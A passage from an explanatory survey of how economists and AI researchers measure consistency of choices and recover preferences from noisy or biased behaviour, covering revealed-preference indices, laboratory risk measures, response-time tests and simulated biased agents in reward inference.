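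Shoppers' supermarket scores were poor predictors of their own scores in other years or for other kinds of food, so they can't be expected to predict much else. The correlation between scores from different pairs of years was between 0.11 and 0.19. The correlation between scores for different kinds of food ranged from about −0.05 to 0.17.

One reason may be that supermarket budgets are hard to measure. The researchers calculated each person's monthly price of meat from the items that person bought, so if someone buys mince in March and steak in April, the price of meat appears to rise even if the shop hasn't changed any prices. But unreliable scores don't seem to be the whole explanation. When the researchers made stronger assumptions about tastes, such as that people buy more of both foods as their budget grows, the supermarket scores agreed with each other better but still didn't match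 the experimental ones.

The high supermarket scores may also reflect habit more than careful choice. Someone who spends about 30 per cent of their food budget on meat every month will look consistent, because a Cobb–Douglas maximiser also spends a fixed share on each good. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled each person's spending shares among that person's budgets thousands of times. They counted someone as an approximate utility maximiser only if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled records had a higher CCEI than the real one. In the experiment, 77 per cent of people passed, compared with only 23 per cent in the supermarket data.

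Some contradictions are probably not mistakes. The shoppers' tastes in spring differed from those in autumn and winter, leaning more towards vegetables. Their tastes also seemed to differ between mealtimes and other times of day. A person who prefers salad in April and stew in November may violate GARP even if they choose what they most want each time.

### Perfect scores for bad choices

A participant in Choi and colleagues' experiment who put everything into the left-hand account, whatever the prices, would be perfectly consistent. A utility function that depends almost entirely on the left-hand account would explain every choice. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever the left-hand one is more expensive, the participant could get more points with the same probability by switching sides. The utility function would represent a careless habit as a strong preference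 for points on the left.

The shopper from the start of this section shows the same problem if we treat X and Y as the two accounts. At prices of 2 and 1, the shopper bought (40, 20), which gives an even chance of 40 or 20 points. The basket (20, 40) gives the same chances but costs 80 instead of 100. The first purchase was therefore a mistake for anyone who cares only about winning points, but on its own it has a CCEI of 1, because the contradiction appears only when the shopper makes the mirror-image mistake in the second month.

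Such mistakes are common. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023) reanalysed data from Choi and colleagues' experiment and two similar ones, with 3,724 people in total. Across these experiments, people bought more of the pricier account in an average of six to nine of their 25 choices, and some of them had a perfect CCEI.

Echenique and colleagues argue that the CCEI is the wrong tool for judging choices about risk. Economists usually assume that people maximise expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. They also usually assume risk aversion, which means that an extra point is worth less to someone who already has more. At the best choice between two equally likely accounts,

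value of an extra point in X / value of an extra point in Y = price of X / price of Y

For (40, 20) to be someone's best choice at prices of 2 and 1, an extra point in X would have to be worth twice as much to them as an extra point in Y. That is impossible for a risk-averse person, because they already have more points in X. Shrinking the budget, as the CCEI does, can't fix this, because it leaves the relative prices unchanged.

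Echenique and colleagues therefore measure how badly someone would have to misjudge relative prices for their choices to make sense. For (40, 20), the person would have to be wrong by a factor of 2, thinking that the two accounts cost the same. For the median participant in the three experiments, the factor was between about 3.1 and 3.7. Misjudging the odds by the same factor would explain the choices equally well. Only five of the 3,724 people fitted the theory exactly.

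This measure was closely related to how people responded to prices, and those who shifted their points towards whichever account was cheaper needed much smaller corrections. The CCEI, by contrast, tended to be high both among people who responded strongly to prices and among those who responded least or in the wrong direction.

The new measure has weaknesses too. A single extreme choice can determine it, and its size depends on the prices in the experiment. It also counts every departure from risk-averse expected utility as an error, although some people may really have other preferences about risk. Finally, it relies on knowing that two accounts are equally likely to pay out, and an analyst studying grocery purchases has no comparable fact for judging how much meat a shopper ought to want.

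### Recovering preferences from inconsistent choices

A low score shows that at least one choice doesn't fit, but not which one. Our shopper's contradiction could mean that the first purchase was a mistake and they prefer (20, 40), or that the second was a mistake and they prefer (40, 20). If X and Y are the two risky accounts, both purchases were mistakes. An analyst again needs an error model to recover preferences.

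Yoram Halevy, Dotan Persitz and Lanny Zrill (2018) use the indices to choose between utility functions. They calculate how much money a person would have wasted if a given function were right, and pick the function with the least waste. Suppose our shopper has a Cobb–Douglas utility function that puts equal weight on X and Y. This function gives (40, 20) and (20, 40) the same utility, and at either month's prices the cheapest way to reach that utility costs 80. The shopper therefore wasted 20 per cent each month. Because the CCEI is 0.8, no utility function can get the waste below 20 per cent in both months.

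Suppose instead that the analyst considers only functions that add X and Y, so a basket's utility is x + y. The shopper could have reached a utility of 60 by spending 60 on the cheaper good, so the apparent waste is 40 per cent. Half of this comes from the shopper's inconsistency, which no function can explain, and the rest comes from the analyst's choice of function. Without this distinction, a poor fit might look like poor decision-making.

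But the method assumes that people's mistakes waste little by their own standards. If some function makes a recurring bias appear to waste little, the method will find it. It would report that the person who always fills the left-hand account prefers that account and wastes nothing.

The swaps index also yields a preference, which is the ranking that needs the fewest swaps. If the dieter eats cake on 60 per cent of evenings, fruit on 30 per cent and yoghurt on 10 per cent, ranking them in that order needs an average of 0.5 swaps an evening. Keeping cake first but ranking yoghurt above fruit needs 0.7. The ranking with the fewest swaps is therefore the one that follows how often she eats each food. If she really prefers yoghurt to fruit, this method infers the wrong preference, as the noisily rational model does.

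Seror (2024), in *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, tries to remove the bias before inferring preferences. In this model, people start from some default option and either exaggerate or understate how far they want to move from it:

observed choice = default + m × (intended choice − default)

If m is below 1, the person pays too little attention and stays too close to the default. If m is above 1, the contrast with the default stands out too much and the person moves too far from it. For each person, Seror finds the m that makes the intended choices as consistent as possible, then fits a utility function to those choices.

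When the default is an equal split between the accounts, the correction raises the average CCEI in Choi and colleagues' data from 0.88 to above 0.99. About three-quarters of people have an m above 1. The correction also lowers estimated risk aversion and greatly weakens the usual finding that women and older people are more risk-averse. If it is right, some of the risk aversion that economists have measured is a bias rather than a preference.

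The correction may not find the true bias, because a large enough m makes almost any choices look consistent. It moves all the intended choices close to the equal split, and someone who always splits equally never contradicts themselves. Our shopper's corrected CCEI is 1 − 0.2/m, so the same two foolish purchases score 0.9 when m is 2 and 0.99 when m is 20. Seror uses Bronars's test to show that random choices from the corrected budgets would still violate GARP, but this doesn't show that random choices would still look inconsistent after the same correction.

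The fall in estimated risk aversion is also puzzling, because for people with an m above 1, the correction moves choices towards the safe option, which would normally make them look more cautious. The results also depend on the assumed default. When Seror replaces the equal split with the random point where the computer placed the cursor, consistency improves less and the pattern in risk aversion is less clear.

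A hypothesis about a more specific bias is easier to disprove. Seror also tested whether the American grocery shoppers paid too much attention to the first digit of a price. The best estimate is that they noticed about 83 per cent of what came after the decimal point, so that $4.99 felt like $4.82. Another researcher found a similar figure, 78 per cent, using different data. But this bias could not explain all of the shoppers' contradictions.

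### Finding individual errors

Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, assumes that each choice is either exactly what the person wants or a random error. The method represents each choice as a point and draws a line between any two choices that contradict each other. Correct choices never contradict each other, so at least one of the two choices joined by a line is an error, and errors tend to have more lines. A program removes the choice with the most lines, recounts, and repeats until no lines are left.

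In simulations with 200 choices and an error rate of 30 per cent, about 90 per cent of the choices the program removed were errors, but it found only 63 per cent of all the errors. With 25 choices, as in Choi and colleagues' experiment, these figures fell to 74 and 28 per cent. Errors close to the right choice are especially hard to find because they barely contradict the person's other choices.

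Dembo then applied the method to an earlier experiment, in which 47 people each made 50 choices between two equally likely accounts. Since it shouldn't matter which account is called X, Dembo added a mirror image of every choice. This exposes some mistakes that GARP would otherwise miss. For example, the mirror image of buying (40, 20) at prices of 2 and 1 is buying (20, 40) at prices of 1 and 2, and the two purchases together form our shopper's contradiction. For the middle half of participants, the estimated error rate was between 5 and 14.5 per cent.

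If errors are random, the older indices are poor estimates of how often people make them. Adding choices to a record can lower the CCEI but never raise it. With enough data, it approaches a limit that depends on which errors are possible, not on how common they are. Someone who slips once in a hundred choices will eventually have the same CCEI as someone who always chooses at random, if the rare slips could land anywhere on the budget line. The difference between their scores may be large after 25 choices, but it shrinks toward zero as the record grows. Varian's index depends on what people want as well as how often they slip, so two people with the same error rate can have different scores.

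The Houtman–Maks index underestimates the number of errors, because when two errors contradict each other, removing one is enough to restore consistency. Dembo's program also tends to underestimate them, so the method includes a correction, but the correction requires knowing how errors are distributed and works only for random errors. A person who always fills the left-hand account when it is more expensive makes mistakes that are consistent with each other, and without the mirror images the program would not remove any of them.

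### When choices are random to begin with

These methods all start from single choices. If somebody faces the same options many times, an analyst can instead record how often they choose each one. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) proposes a way to judge whether these frequencies are consistent.

One method counts an option as acceptable if the person chooses it at least a fraction λ as often as the option they choose most from the same set. For every λ between 0 and 1, it tests whether a preference could explain which options are acceptable in every set. One person is at least as rational as another if their choices pass the test at every λ where the other person's do.

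Suppose the dieter has three equally common moods. In the first she ranks cake above fruit above yoghurt, in the second fruit above yoghurt above cake, and in the third yoghurt above cake above fruit. When offered two desserts at a time, she chooses cake over fruit, fruit over yoghurt, and yoghurt over cake, each two times in three. If λ is above a half, only the more popular dessert in each pair is acceptable, and her preferences form a cycle. If λ is a half or less, both are acceptable, and she might like all three equally.

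Ok and Tserenjigmid dispute the common view among economists that someone who maximises a randomly changing utility function is rational. They compare such a person to a politician who tosses a coin before each statement to decide whether to speak as a republican or a socialist. In two experiments with 26 people in total, they found four whose preferences formed a cycle but still fitted a random utility model.

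People who follow the noisily rational model get the highest possible consistency score. A dieter who wants fruit but chooses cake four times in five also gets the highest score if temptation raises cake's utility by the same amount every time.

People who choose uniformly at random also get the highest rating, because they might like all the options equally. The swaps index gives them the lowest rating, because it allows only rankings without ties. Bronars uses uniformly random choice to represent someone with no preferences.

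## Laboratory choices: when noise is mistaken for a preference

Consistency scores measure how far people contradict themselves, but many laboratory economists want to measure a preference, such as how much someone dislikes risk. They often estimate it from a short series of choices. Whether random errors in those choices cancel out depends on which options the experimenter offers.

A common tool is the price list, a table in which each row offers a choice between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option improves from row to row, so a careful person starts with the safe option and switches at some point. The more a person dislikes risk, the later they switch. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, switches as soon as the risky option pays more on average.

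Suppose a risk-neutral person should take the safe option in the first four rows of a ten-row list, but answers each row wrongly with probability 0.3. On average, they will take the safe option 2.8 times in the first four rows and 1.8 times in the other six. The total of 4.6 is more than four, so they look risk-averse. If the experimenter changes the payoffs so that the right number of safe choices is six, the same person averages 4.2 + 1.2 = 5.4, which is fewer than six, and looks risk-seeking.

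The errors favour neither option, but the first list has six rows where an error adds a safe choice and only four where an error removes one. If the right number is n and the error rate is e, the average is

n + e × (10 − 2n)

so errors always pull the count towards five. Repeating the list a thousand times would give an average very close to 4.6, not 4. An analyst who knows the error rate can solve the equation for n and recover the right answer, but one who only counts safe choices will mistake noise for a preference.

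The bias is smaller if people make most of their mistakes when the options are close in value, as the noisily rational model assumes. Suppose the appeal of the risky option rises by the same amount in every row, and the person still makes about three mistakes per list. The average is then 4.3 instead of 4.6, because mistakes just before the switching point mostly cancel those just after it.

### Cognitive ability and risk aversion

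This bias can create false links between preferences and other traits. Studies of German adults, Chilean school leavers and trainee truck drivers found that people with lower cognitive ability were more averse to risk. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) suspected that these people were just making more mistakes, on choice lists where mistakes look like risk aversion.

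To test this, they used two lists of choices that should bias the results in opposite directions. Every choice was between two gambles with equally likely outcomes. On the first list, the safer gamble paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns, and the riskier one paid 5 or an amount that rose from 60 to 220. On the second, the safer gamble paid 25 or 45, and the riskier one paid 5 or an amount that rose from 40 to 215.

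Economists often describe attitudes to risk with the utility function

u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

where x is the payoff and ρ measures risk aversion. A risk-neutral person has a ρ of 0. The average estimate in this experiment was about 0.25, and a person with that value who made no mistakes would take the safer gamble three times on the first list and six times on the second. If the person answered wrongly 30 per cent of the time, these numbers would become 4.2 and 5.4. Mistakes would therefore make the person look more cautious on the first list and less cautious on the second.

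Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, invited a random sample of adults to take part online. Participants also had ten minutes to complete 20 patterns of symbols from an intelligence test. About a year after the first list, the researchers invited the same people back for the second. They excluded anyone who chose the same side in every row, which left 1,756 people for the first list and 1,142 for the second.

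In the 2013 version of the paper, Andersson and colleagues report that the correlation between puzzle scores and safe choices was −0.073 on the first list and +0.114 on the second. Both correlations are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Among the 905 people who switched at least once on each list, the correlations were −0.120 and +0.084. A researcher with only the first list would have concluded that cleverer people take more risks, and one with only the second would have concluded the opposite.

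The researchers then combined the lists and estimated risk aversion and noise jointly. When they assumed that everyone was equally noisy, higher scores went with slightly lower risk aversion. When they let noise vary with ability, age, education and personality, people with higher scores were clearly less noisy, but the link with risk aversion was no longer statistically significant. It had been only marginally significant to begin with, so the opposite correlations are the stronger evidence. Ability and risk aversion may still be related, but a single list can't establish that.

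The mistakes may not be purely random either. Andersson and colleagues note that the results of earlier experiments are consistent with people tending to switch near the middle of whatever list they see. This tendency is a systematic bias, but it pulls the count towards five just as random errors do. If it were stronger in people with lower scores, the same pair of correlations would appear.

The difference matters for policy. People with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own shares than others with similar wealth and education. If this is because they dislike risk, a campaign to get them to invest could work against their wishes. If it is because they find the choice hard and make mistakes, clearer financial products could help them.

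### When the logit model reverses risk aversion

Estimating noise and preferences together requires an error model, and a standard one can produce strange results. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) gives the example of choosing between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. Someone with the utility function above prefers the gamble if ρ is below about 0.19 and the $5 if ρ is higher. People should take the gamble less often the more they dislike risk.

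The usual logit model adds an independent error to the expected utility of each option. The middle column below shows how often this model predicts that people will take the gamble when β is 1.

| Risk aversion (ρ) | Errors in utility | Errors in risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.19 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% |

The predictions make sense up to a ρ of about 0.75. Above that, the model predicts that people who dislike risk more will take the gamble more often.

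This happens because raising ρ also changes the scale of the utilities. When ρ is 2, the utility of a payoff is −1 divided by the payoff, so every payoff from $1 to $60 has a utility between −1 and about −0.02. The utility of the $5 is 0.7 higher than the expected utility of the gamble. When ρ is 5, the gap is about 0.2. The errors stay the same size while the gap shrinks, so the predicted chance of choosing the $5 moves back towards 50%.

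As a result, two very different people can be equally likely to take the gamble. Someone who takes it a third of the time could have a ρ of about 0.32 or 2, and the analyst can't tell which from this choice alone. If someone takes it only 10 per cent of the time, no ρ fits unless the analyst also raises β.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects every pair of gambles in which one is riskier in their sense. Their proof covers Gumbel and other errors, as long as the errors are independent, follow the same distribution and are added to one of two standard utility functions. The problem gets worse as the payoffs grow, because the reversal begins closer and closer to the point where the person is indifferent between the gambles.

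Their solution is to add the error to ρ instead of to the utilities. A person's attitude to risk then varies from one occasion to the next, and they take the gamble whenever ρ plus the error is below 0.19. The right-hand column shows the predictions if these errors follow a logistic distribution (roughly a bell curve) with a scale of 1. The probability of gambling now falls steadily as ρ rises.

The researchers fitted both models to the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment. The average estimate of ρ was 0.66 with errors in utility and 0.75 with errors in risk aversion. For the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The comparison doesn't establish which model's estimates are more accurate, but they differ most for the most cautious participants, where the theory predicts the most serious problems. The same reversal can occur when economists measure patience,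 but the two models' estimates of patience were almost identical.

The alternative model predicts that nobody will ever choose an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion, such as $5 for sure when they could have $6 for sure. But real people occasionally do. Analysts can allow for this by adding a small chance that people answer at random.

### Noise in how people perceive the options

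Both models assume that people know what the options are but make errors in comparing them. Noise can also enter earlier, when people take in the numbers. In 2021 Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed that people perceive amounts of money imprecisely, much as they perceive brightness or loudness. It is sensible to adjust an imprecise impression towards what is typical, so people underestimate unusually large amounts and overestimate unusually small ones.

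Suppose that, because of this adjustment, estimates move only three-quarters as far as the true amounts on a logarithmic scale. An amount twice as large as another then seems only about 1.7 times as large on average. A risk-neutral person choosing between $10 for sure and an even chance of a prize should take the gamble if the prize is above $20. But the prize has to seem twice as large as the $10, so on average this person requires a prize of about $25. An analyst who assumes that people perceive the amounts correctly would infer a ρ of 0.25, even though this person is risk-neutral.

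So although the impressions are random, the adjustment turns them into a systematic bias.

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber studied a similar effect in 2023 by measuring cognitive uncertainty, their term for how unsure people are that their decision is the best one for them. People who were less sure responded less to changes in probability, and their answers stayed closer to the middle. Making the problems more complex had the same effect.

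A 10 per cent chance of $25 pays $2.50 on average, and a 90 per cent chance pays $22.50. A person who is uncertain how to value these gambles, and so moves both values 30 per cent of the way towards $12.50, would say $5.50 and $19.50. This person seems to love long shots and dislike small risks of missing out, but the same uncertainty produces both answers.

### Mistakes without any risk

Overvaluing long shots is one of the patterns in prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Dozens of studies, possibly hundreds, have replicated these patterns, according to the research blog Data Colada. For example, people will pay more than $1 for a 1 per cent chance of winning $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $100. The pattern reverses for likely gains and losses, and economists call the four cases the fourfold pattern. Prospect theory also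 includes loss aversion, the tendency for losses to affect people more than equal gains.

These patterns could reflect what people want or how they misjudge complicated options. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate the two by removing the risk. Each gamble had a "mirror" that paid the gamble's average for certain but was described in the same piecemeal way. For example, the mirror of a 10 per cent chance of $25 paid 10 per cent of $25. This is worth exactly $2.50 to anyone who wants more money, whatever they think about risk, so any other valuation is a mistake.

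Participants' valuations of the mirrors showed the same patterns as their valuations of the gambles, often just as strongly. They appeared to distort probabilities and to be averse to losses, even though the mirrors involved no probabilities and participants could not lose. Those who showed stronger patterns in one task tended to show them in the other. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to complexity.

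Critics argue that many participants misunderstood the task. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75 per cent of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. This group accounted for the similarity between gambles and mirrors, and chose clearly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in previous studies. The other 25 per cent mostly valued the mirrors correctly but valued the gambles as prospect theory predicts.

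A revised version of the comment adds that noisy answers can produce the fourfold pattern on their own, for the same reason as in the price list. Suppose people can give any value from $0 to $25, 70 per cent of them answer correctly, and the rest answer at random. The average value is then 0.7 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $5.50 for the 10 per cent mirror and $19.50 for the 90 per cent mirror. The averages would be the same if everyone moved 30 per cent of the way from the correct value towards the middle.

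The median, or middle answer, distinguishes these two explanations, because it is $2.50 if a minority answers at random and $5.50 if everyone drifts towards the middle. *"Complexity" 2* (Simonsohn, 2025) defends medians against Oprea's objections that small changes in the data would alter them and that they represent people's overall tendencies poorly. The example lends some support to the second objection, because the median would still be $2.50 if slightly more than half of the participants answered at random.

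Oprea also says that his critics refute claims he never made. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, he denies wanting to replace prospect theory with complexity. He regards prospect theory as a description of behaviour and says economists have long been unsure exactly what it describes. His longer response defends the narrower claim that complexity influences how people value gambles.

The reanalysis considerably weakens the original conclusion. Someone who mistakes a mirror for a gamble will value it like one, so similar answers for mirrors and gambles could come from a real attitude to risk combined with a misunderstanding. People who pass comprehension tests are probably better than average at handling complexity, though, so their answers don't show how much it affects everyone else. Still, even these people valued real gambles differently from their average payoffs, and their correct answers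 for the mirrors make arithmetic errors a less likely explanation.

### What response times add

In all of these disputes, the answer depends on what researchers assume about errors. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that researchers can sometimes drop one of these assumptions if they also record how long each choice takes.

They first state a problem that specialists already knew about. Suppose the gap between the utilities of two options varies from one occasion to the next, and the average gap reflects the person's true preference. Without further assumptions about how the gap varies, we can't infer anything about the average from how often the person chooses each option.

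For example, suppose the dieter prefers cake to fruit by 1 point on eight evenings out of ten, and fruit to cake by 5 points on the other two. She eats cake on 80 per cent of evenings, but her average preference for cake is (8 × 1 − 2 × 5)/10 = −0.2, so on average she prefers fruit. This cannot happen in the noisily rational model, where errors are symmetric, meaning equally likely to favour either option by any given amount.

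Modelling errors as variation in risk aversion, as Apesteguia and Ballester recommend, can easily break this symmetry. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone whose attitude to risk varies, choosing between 1 for sure and a 5 per cent chance of 20. This person takes the gamble only 40 per cent of the time, but its utility is higher on average. The gamble's advantage in utility can reach 2.31 when they favour it, while the safe option's advantage never exceeds 0.83. An analyst who assumes symmetric errors would wrongly infer that the person prefers the safe option.

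Response times help because people usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Psychologists have found the same pattern even when people judge which of two numbers is larger. If the dieter rarely chooses fruit and takes a long time when she does, she probably has only a slight preference for it on those evenings, too slight to outweigh her preference for cake on the many others.

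To make this precise, an analyst picks a time limit and counts how often she chose each dessert within it. If cake is at least as common as fruit for every possible limit, then she likes cake at least as much on average. If it is also strictly more common for some limit, she strictly prefers it. In symbols, let p be the probability that she chooses cake, and let F(t) be the fraction of choices of a given dessert that she makes within time t. The condition is

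p × F_cake(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_fruit(t) for every t

Suppose she takes three seconds to choose cake and five to choose fruit, and these ten evenings are typical. Cake then leads at every time limit of three seconds or more, so the test shows that she prefers cake. If she takes only one second to choose fruit, fruit leads at a limit of two seconds and the test is inconclusive. An inconclusive result is right for the dieter with two strong cravings for fruit, because she would choose fruit quickly when she craved it.

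The proof relies on the fact that each time limit corresponds to a certain size of gap. The choices made within a short limit are those with large gaps, and longer limits add choices with smaller ones. If cake leads at every limit, then gaps larger than any size v favour cake at least as often as they favour fruit. The average gap is

∫ [P(gap > v in favour of cake) − P(gap > v in favour of fruit)] dv

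with v running from 0 upwards. Every term is zero or positive, so the average can't favour fruit. The analyst doesn't need to know how many seconds correspond to a given gap, only that larger gaps lead to faster choices and that the relationship is the same for both desserts.

If the analyst assumes symmetric errors, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the person never compared. Suppose the dieter chooses cake over fruit 60 per cent of the time and cake over yoghurt 80 per cent of the time. To find out whether she prefers fruit to yoghurt, the analyst needs to compare the two average gaps without knowing how gaps translate into seconds.

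If errors are symmetric, the gap is more than twice its average as often as it is below zero, which is when she rejects cake. Against yoghurt, this is 20 per cent of all evenings, or a quarter of the evenings when she chooses cake. The cutoff time for the fastest quarter of those choices therefore corresponds to a gap of twice the average. Against fruit, she rejects cake on 40 per cent of evenings and chooses it on 60 per cent, so the analyst uses the cutoff for the fastest two-thirds. If the cutoff time is longer for fruit than for yoghurt, the average gap between cake and fruit is smaller, so she prefers fruit to yoghurt. Comparing her average response times instead could give the wrong answer.

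Psychologists often explain response times with drift-diffusion models, in which evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their test finds every preference correctly in data from standard versions of these models, and from any other model that has symmetric errors and faster choices when the options differ more in value. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that the simplest drift-diffusion model gives the same choice probabilities as logit when the analyst ignores response times. In an experiment on choices between earlier and later payments, adding response times improved predictions and changed some of the estimated preferences.

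The test compares two options at a time and needs enough repeated choices to show how response times vary. It still works if the times vary randomly for reasons unrelated to the choice, but a delay that affects only one option can distort the result. If the dieter has to peel her fruit before the clock stops, her fruit choices will look hesitant even when she is sure about them.

Systematic bias is a more serious problem, because the proof assumes that departures from the person's true preference average out to zero. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses make response times harder to interpret. Suppose the dieter prefers fruit but grabs cake on impulse on most evenings, and eats fruit only after a long struggle. Cake is then both her more frequent and her faster choice, so whatever time limit is used, she chooses cake within it more often than fruit, and the test wrongly indicates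 that she prefers cake.

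## Simulations: inferring the goals of agents with known biases

We know the response-time test is wrong about the impulsive dieter's preference only because we decided in advance that she prefers fruit. Similarly, in a simulation, the programmer chooses an artificial agent's reward function and bias, so they can check what an inference method recovers from the agent's behaviour.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents instead of recruiting people because real people have several biases at once, some of them undiscovered, and researchers can't choose which ones a participant has. Participants' answers about what they want may also contain mistakes. The drawback is that a simulation can only show what would follow if people had these biases, not whether they do.

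### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state to someone who always acts optimally:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r is the reward for that step. The sum averages over the possible next states, and "max" picks the best action.

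Because V appears on both sides, a program solves the equation with a method called value iteration. It sets every value to 0, calculates the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new values, and repeats this until the values stop changing. Suppose a corridor has a reward of 10 at the end and γ is 0.9. After one round, the square next to the reward is worth 10 and every other square is still worth 0. After two rounds, the square before it is worth 9, and after three rounds, the one before that is worth 8.1.

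Each bias changes one part of this calculation. In the table, "rescales" means adjusting the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

| Bias | What the agent does differently | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Makes noisily rational choices instead of the best ones | With β = 1, it picks an option worth 1 more than the alternative 73% of the time |
| Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n and rescales | With n = 2, an 80% chance seems like 94% |
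| Optimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescales | With ω = 1, an even chance of 1 or 0 seems like a 73% chance of 1 |
| Loss aversion | Feels a gain of x as log(1 + x) and a loss of x as −c × log(1 + x) | With c = 2, a gain of 10 feels like 2.4 and a loss of 10 like −4.8 |
| Focus on peaks | Cares about the best moment instead of the total | Rewards of 0, 0 and 4 beat rewards of 3, 3 and 3 |
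| Heavy discounting | Uses a lower γ | With γ = 0.5, a reward of 10 two steps later counts as 2.5 |
| Short horizon | Stops after h rounds | With h = 2, it can't see a reward three steps away |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Divides the total by 1 + k × value of the next state | With k = 1, a reward of 1 that comes d steps later is worth 1/(1 + d) |

Some settings produce the opposite bias. A negative ω makes the agent pessimistic, and an n below 1 makes it underestimate its control over events.

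### What a known bias can reveal

The researchers generated 20 random problems, each with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of two next states. Three of the states gave a reward when the agent left them. Each reward could take one of four values, so there were 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The agents took 3, 15 or 30 steps. The analyst knew the type and strength of each agent's bias and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every reward function.

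Chan and colleagues scored the analyst by log loss, the negative log of the probability that the analyst gives to the true reward function. The log loss is 4.16 when the analyst treats all 64 functions as equally likely, 0.69 when the true one gets a probability of one half, and 0 when it gets a probability of 1.

For every bias except loss aversion, there was some strength at which the analyst, given enough data, learned more from the biased agent than from a perfectly rational one, though one would expect the rational agent to be easier to understand. With 30 steps, the most informative agent was a very optimistic one (ω = 3.16). The second was an agent with an n of 0.1, which treats an 80 per cent chance as roughly 53 per cent, and the third was a noisily rational one with β = 10.

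The researchers picked these settings as the best for each bias after seeing the results. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. The simulations show that a bias can be informative, but not that biases usually are.

The reason is easiest to see with random errors. As Krishnamurthy noted, these reveal the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Suppose cake is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 to the dieter and fruit is worth 0. If she is perfectly rational, she eats cake every evening in all four cases. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she eats fruit on 27, 12, 5 or 2 per cent of evenings, respectively.

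Chan and colleagues prove this for any number of possible values. They measure how much an analyst can learn from behaviour by the mutual information between the agent's policy and the reward, or how much knowing the policy lowers the analyst's log loss. In choices like the dieter's, the analyst can infer the reward exactly from a noisily rational policy but learns nothing about it from a perfectly rational one. The proof requires the analyst to know β, since choices alone determine only β times the utility gap.

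Copying the rational version of the dieter already gives the best result, but a helper still needs to know how much she likes cake in case circumstances change. Suppose the house has run out of cake and the helper could try a distant bakery, with a 40 per cent chance of finding some and a 60 per cent chance of a wasted trip, worth −1 to her. If cake is worth 1 to her, the trip is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the helper should stay at home. If cake is worth 2, the trip is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the helper should go. The helper can use the noisy dieter's past choices to make this decision, but not the rational dieter's.

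Systematic biases can be informative for the same reason. The researchers also simulated agents on a frozen lake of 25 squares, with holes that carried a penalty of 10 and two squares with rewards between 0 and 4. In one layout, a rational agent made a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the other reward was 0 or 1. An agent that planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward when it was 1 but not when it was 0. It missed the larger reward by doing so, but the analyst could infer from its choice what the smaller one was worth.

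### A short-sighted driver

Chan and colleagues then used a driving simulator. The driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, where there are two slower cars, without losing speed. The analyst knows everything about the driver's reward except the weight on keeping up speed, which is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, makes the first move, then plans again.

A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars no matter how much weight is placed on speed. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead also merges there if the weight is low, but tries to overtake the front car by going off the road if the weight is high enough.

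With four equally likely weights, a guess has a log loss of log 4, or 1.386. Watching the seven-step driver reduced the loss only to 1.383, while watching the short-sighted drivers reduced it to 0.824 (five-step) and 0.690 (three-step). The five-step driver's reduction almost exactly matches the average reduction from separating one weight from the other three, which is 0.562. The three-step driver's almost exactly matches the reduction from separating two weights from the other two, which is 0.693. So even the most informative driver apparently revealed only whether the weight was in the upper or lower half of the range.

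A second inference method, which produces a single best estimate of all the weights, gave similar results. On a scale where 1 means the inferred weights have exactly the right proportions, it scored 0.999 for the three-step driver, 0.940 for the five-step driver and 0.350 for the seven-step driver. The method started its search from the true weights, which made the test easier. The weights inferred from the five-step driver led to better driving than those from the three-step driver, although they were less accurate. On a scale where 0 is going straight ahead at constant speed and 1 is optimal driving, a car scored 0.981 with the five-step driver's inferred weights and 0.939 with the three-step driver's.

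In both analyses, the analyst knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might deliberately act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the robot can learn more from them. The researchers have not tried this with real people.

### Treating a bias as noise

Analysts usually don't know which bias a person has, so Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an analyst who treated every biased agent as noisily rational, with a β of 10. This worsened the inference far more than any difference between the biases had when the analyst modelled them correctly. In some cases, the analyst would have done better to ignore the behaviour and treat all the reward functions as equally likely. The researchers found the same in the driving simulator.

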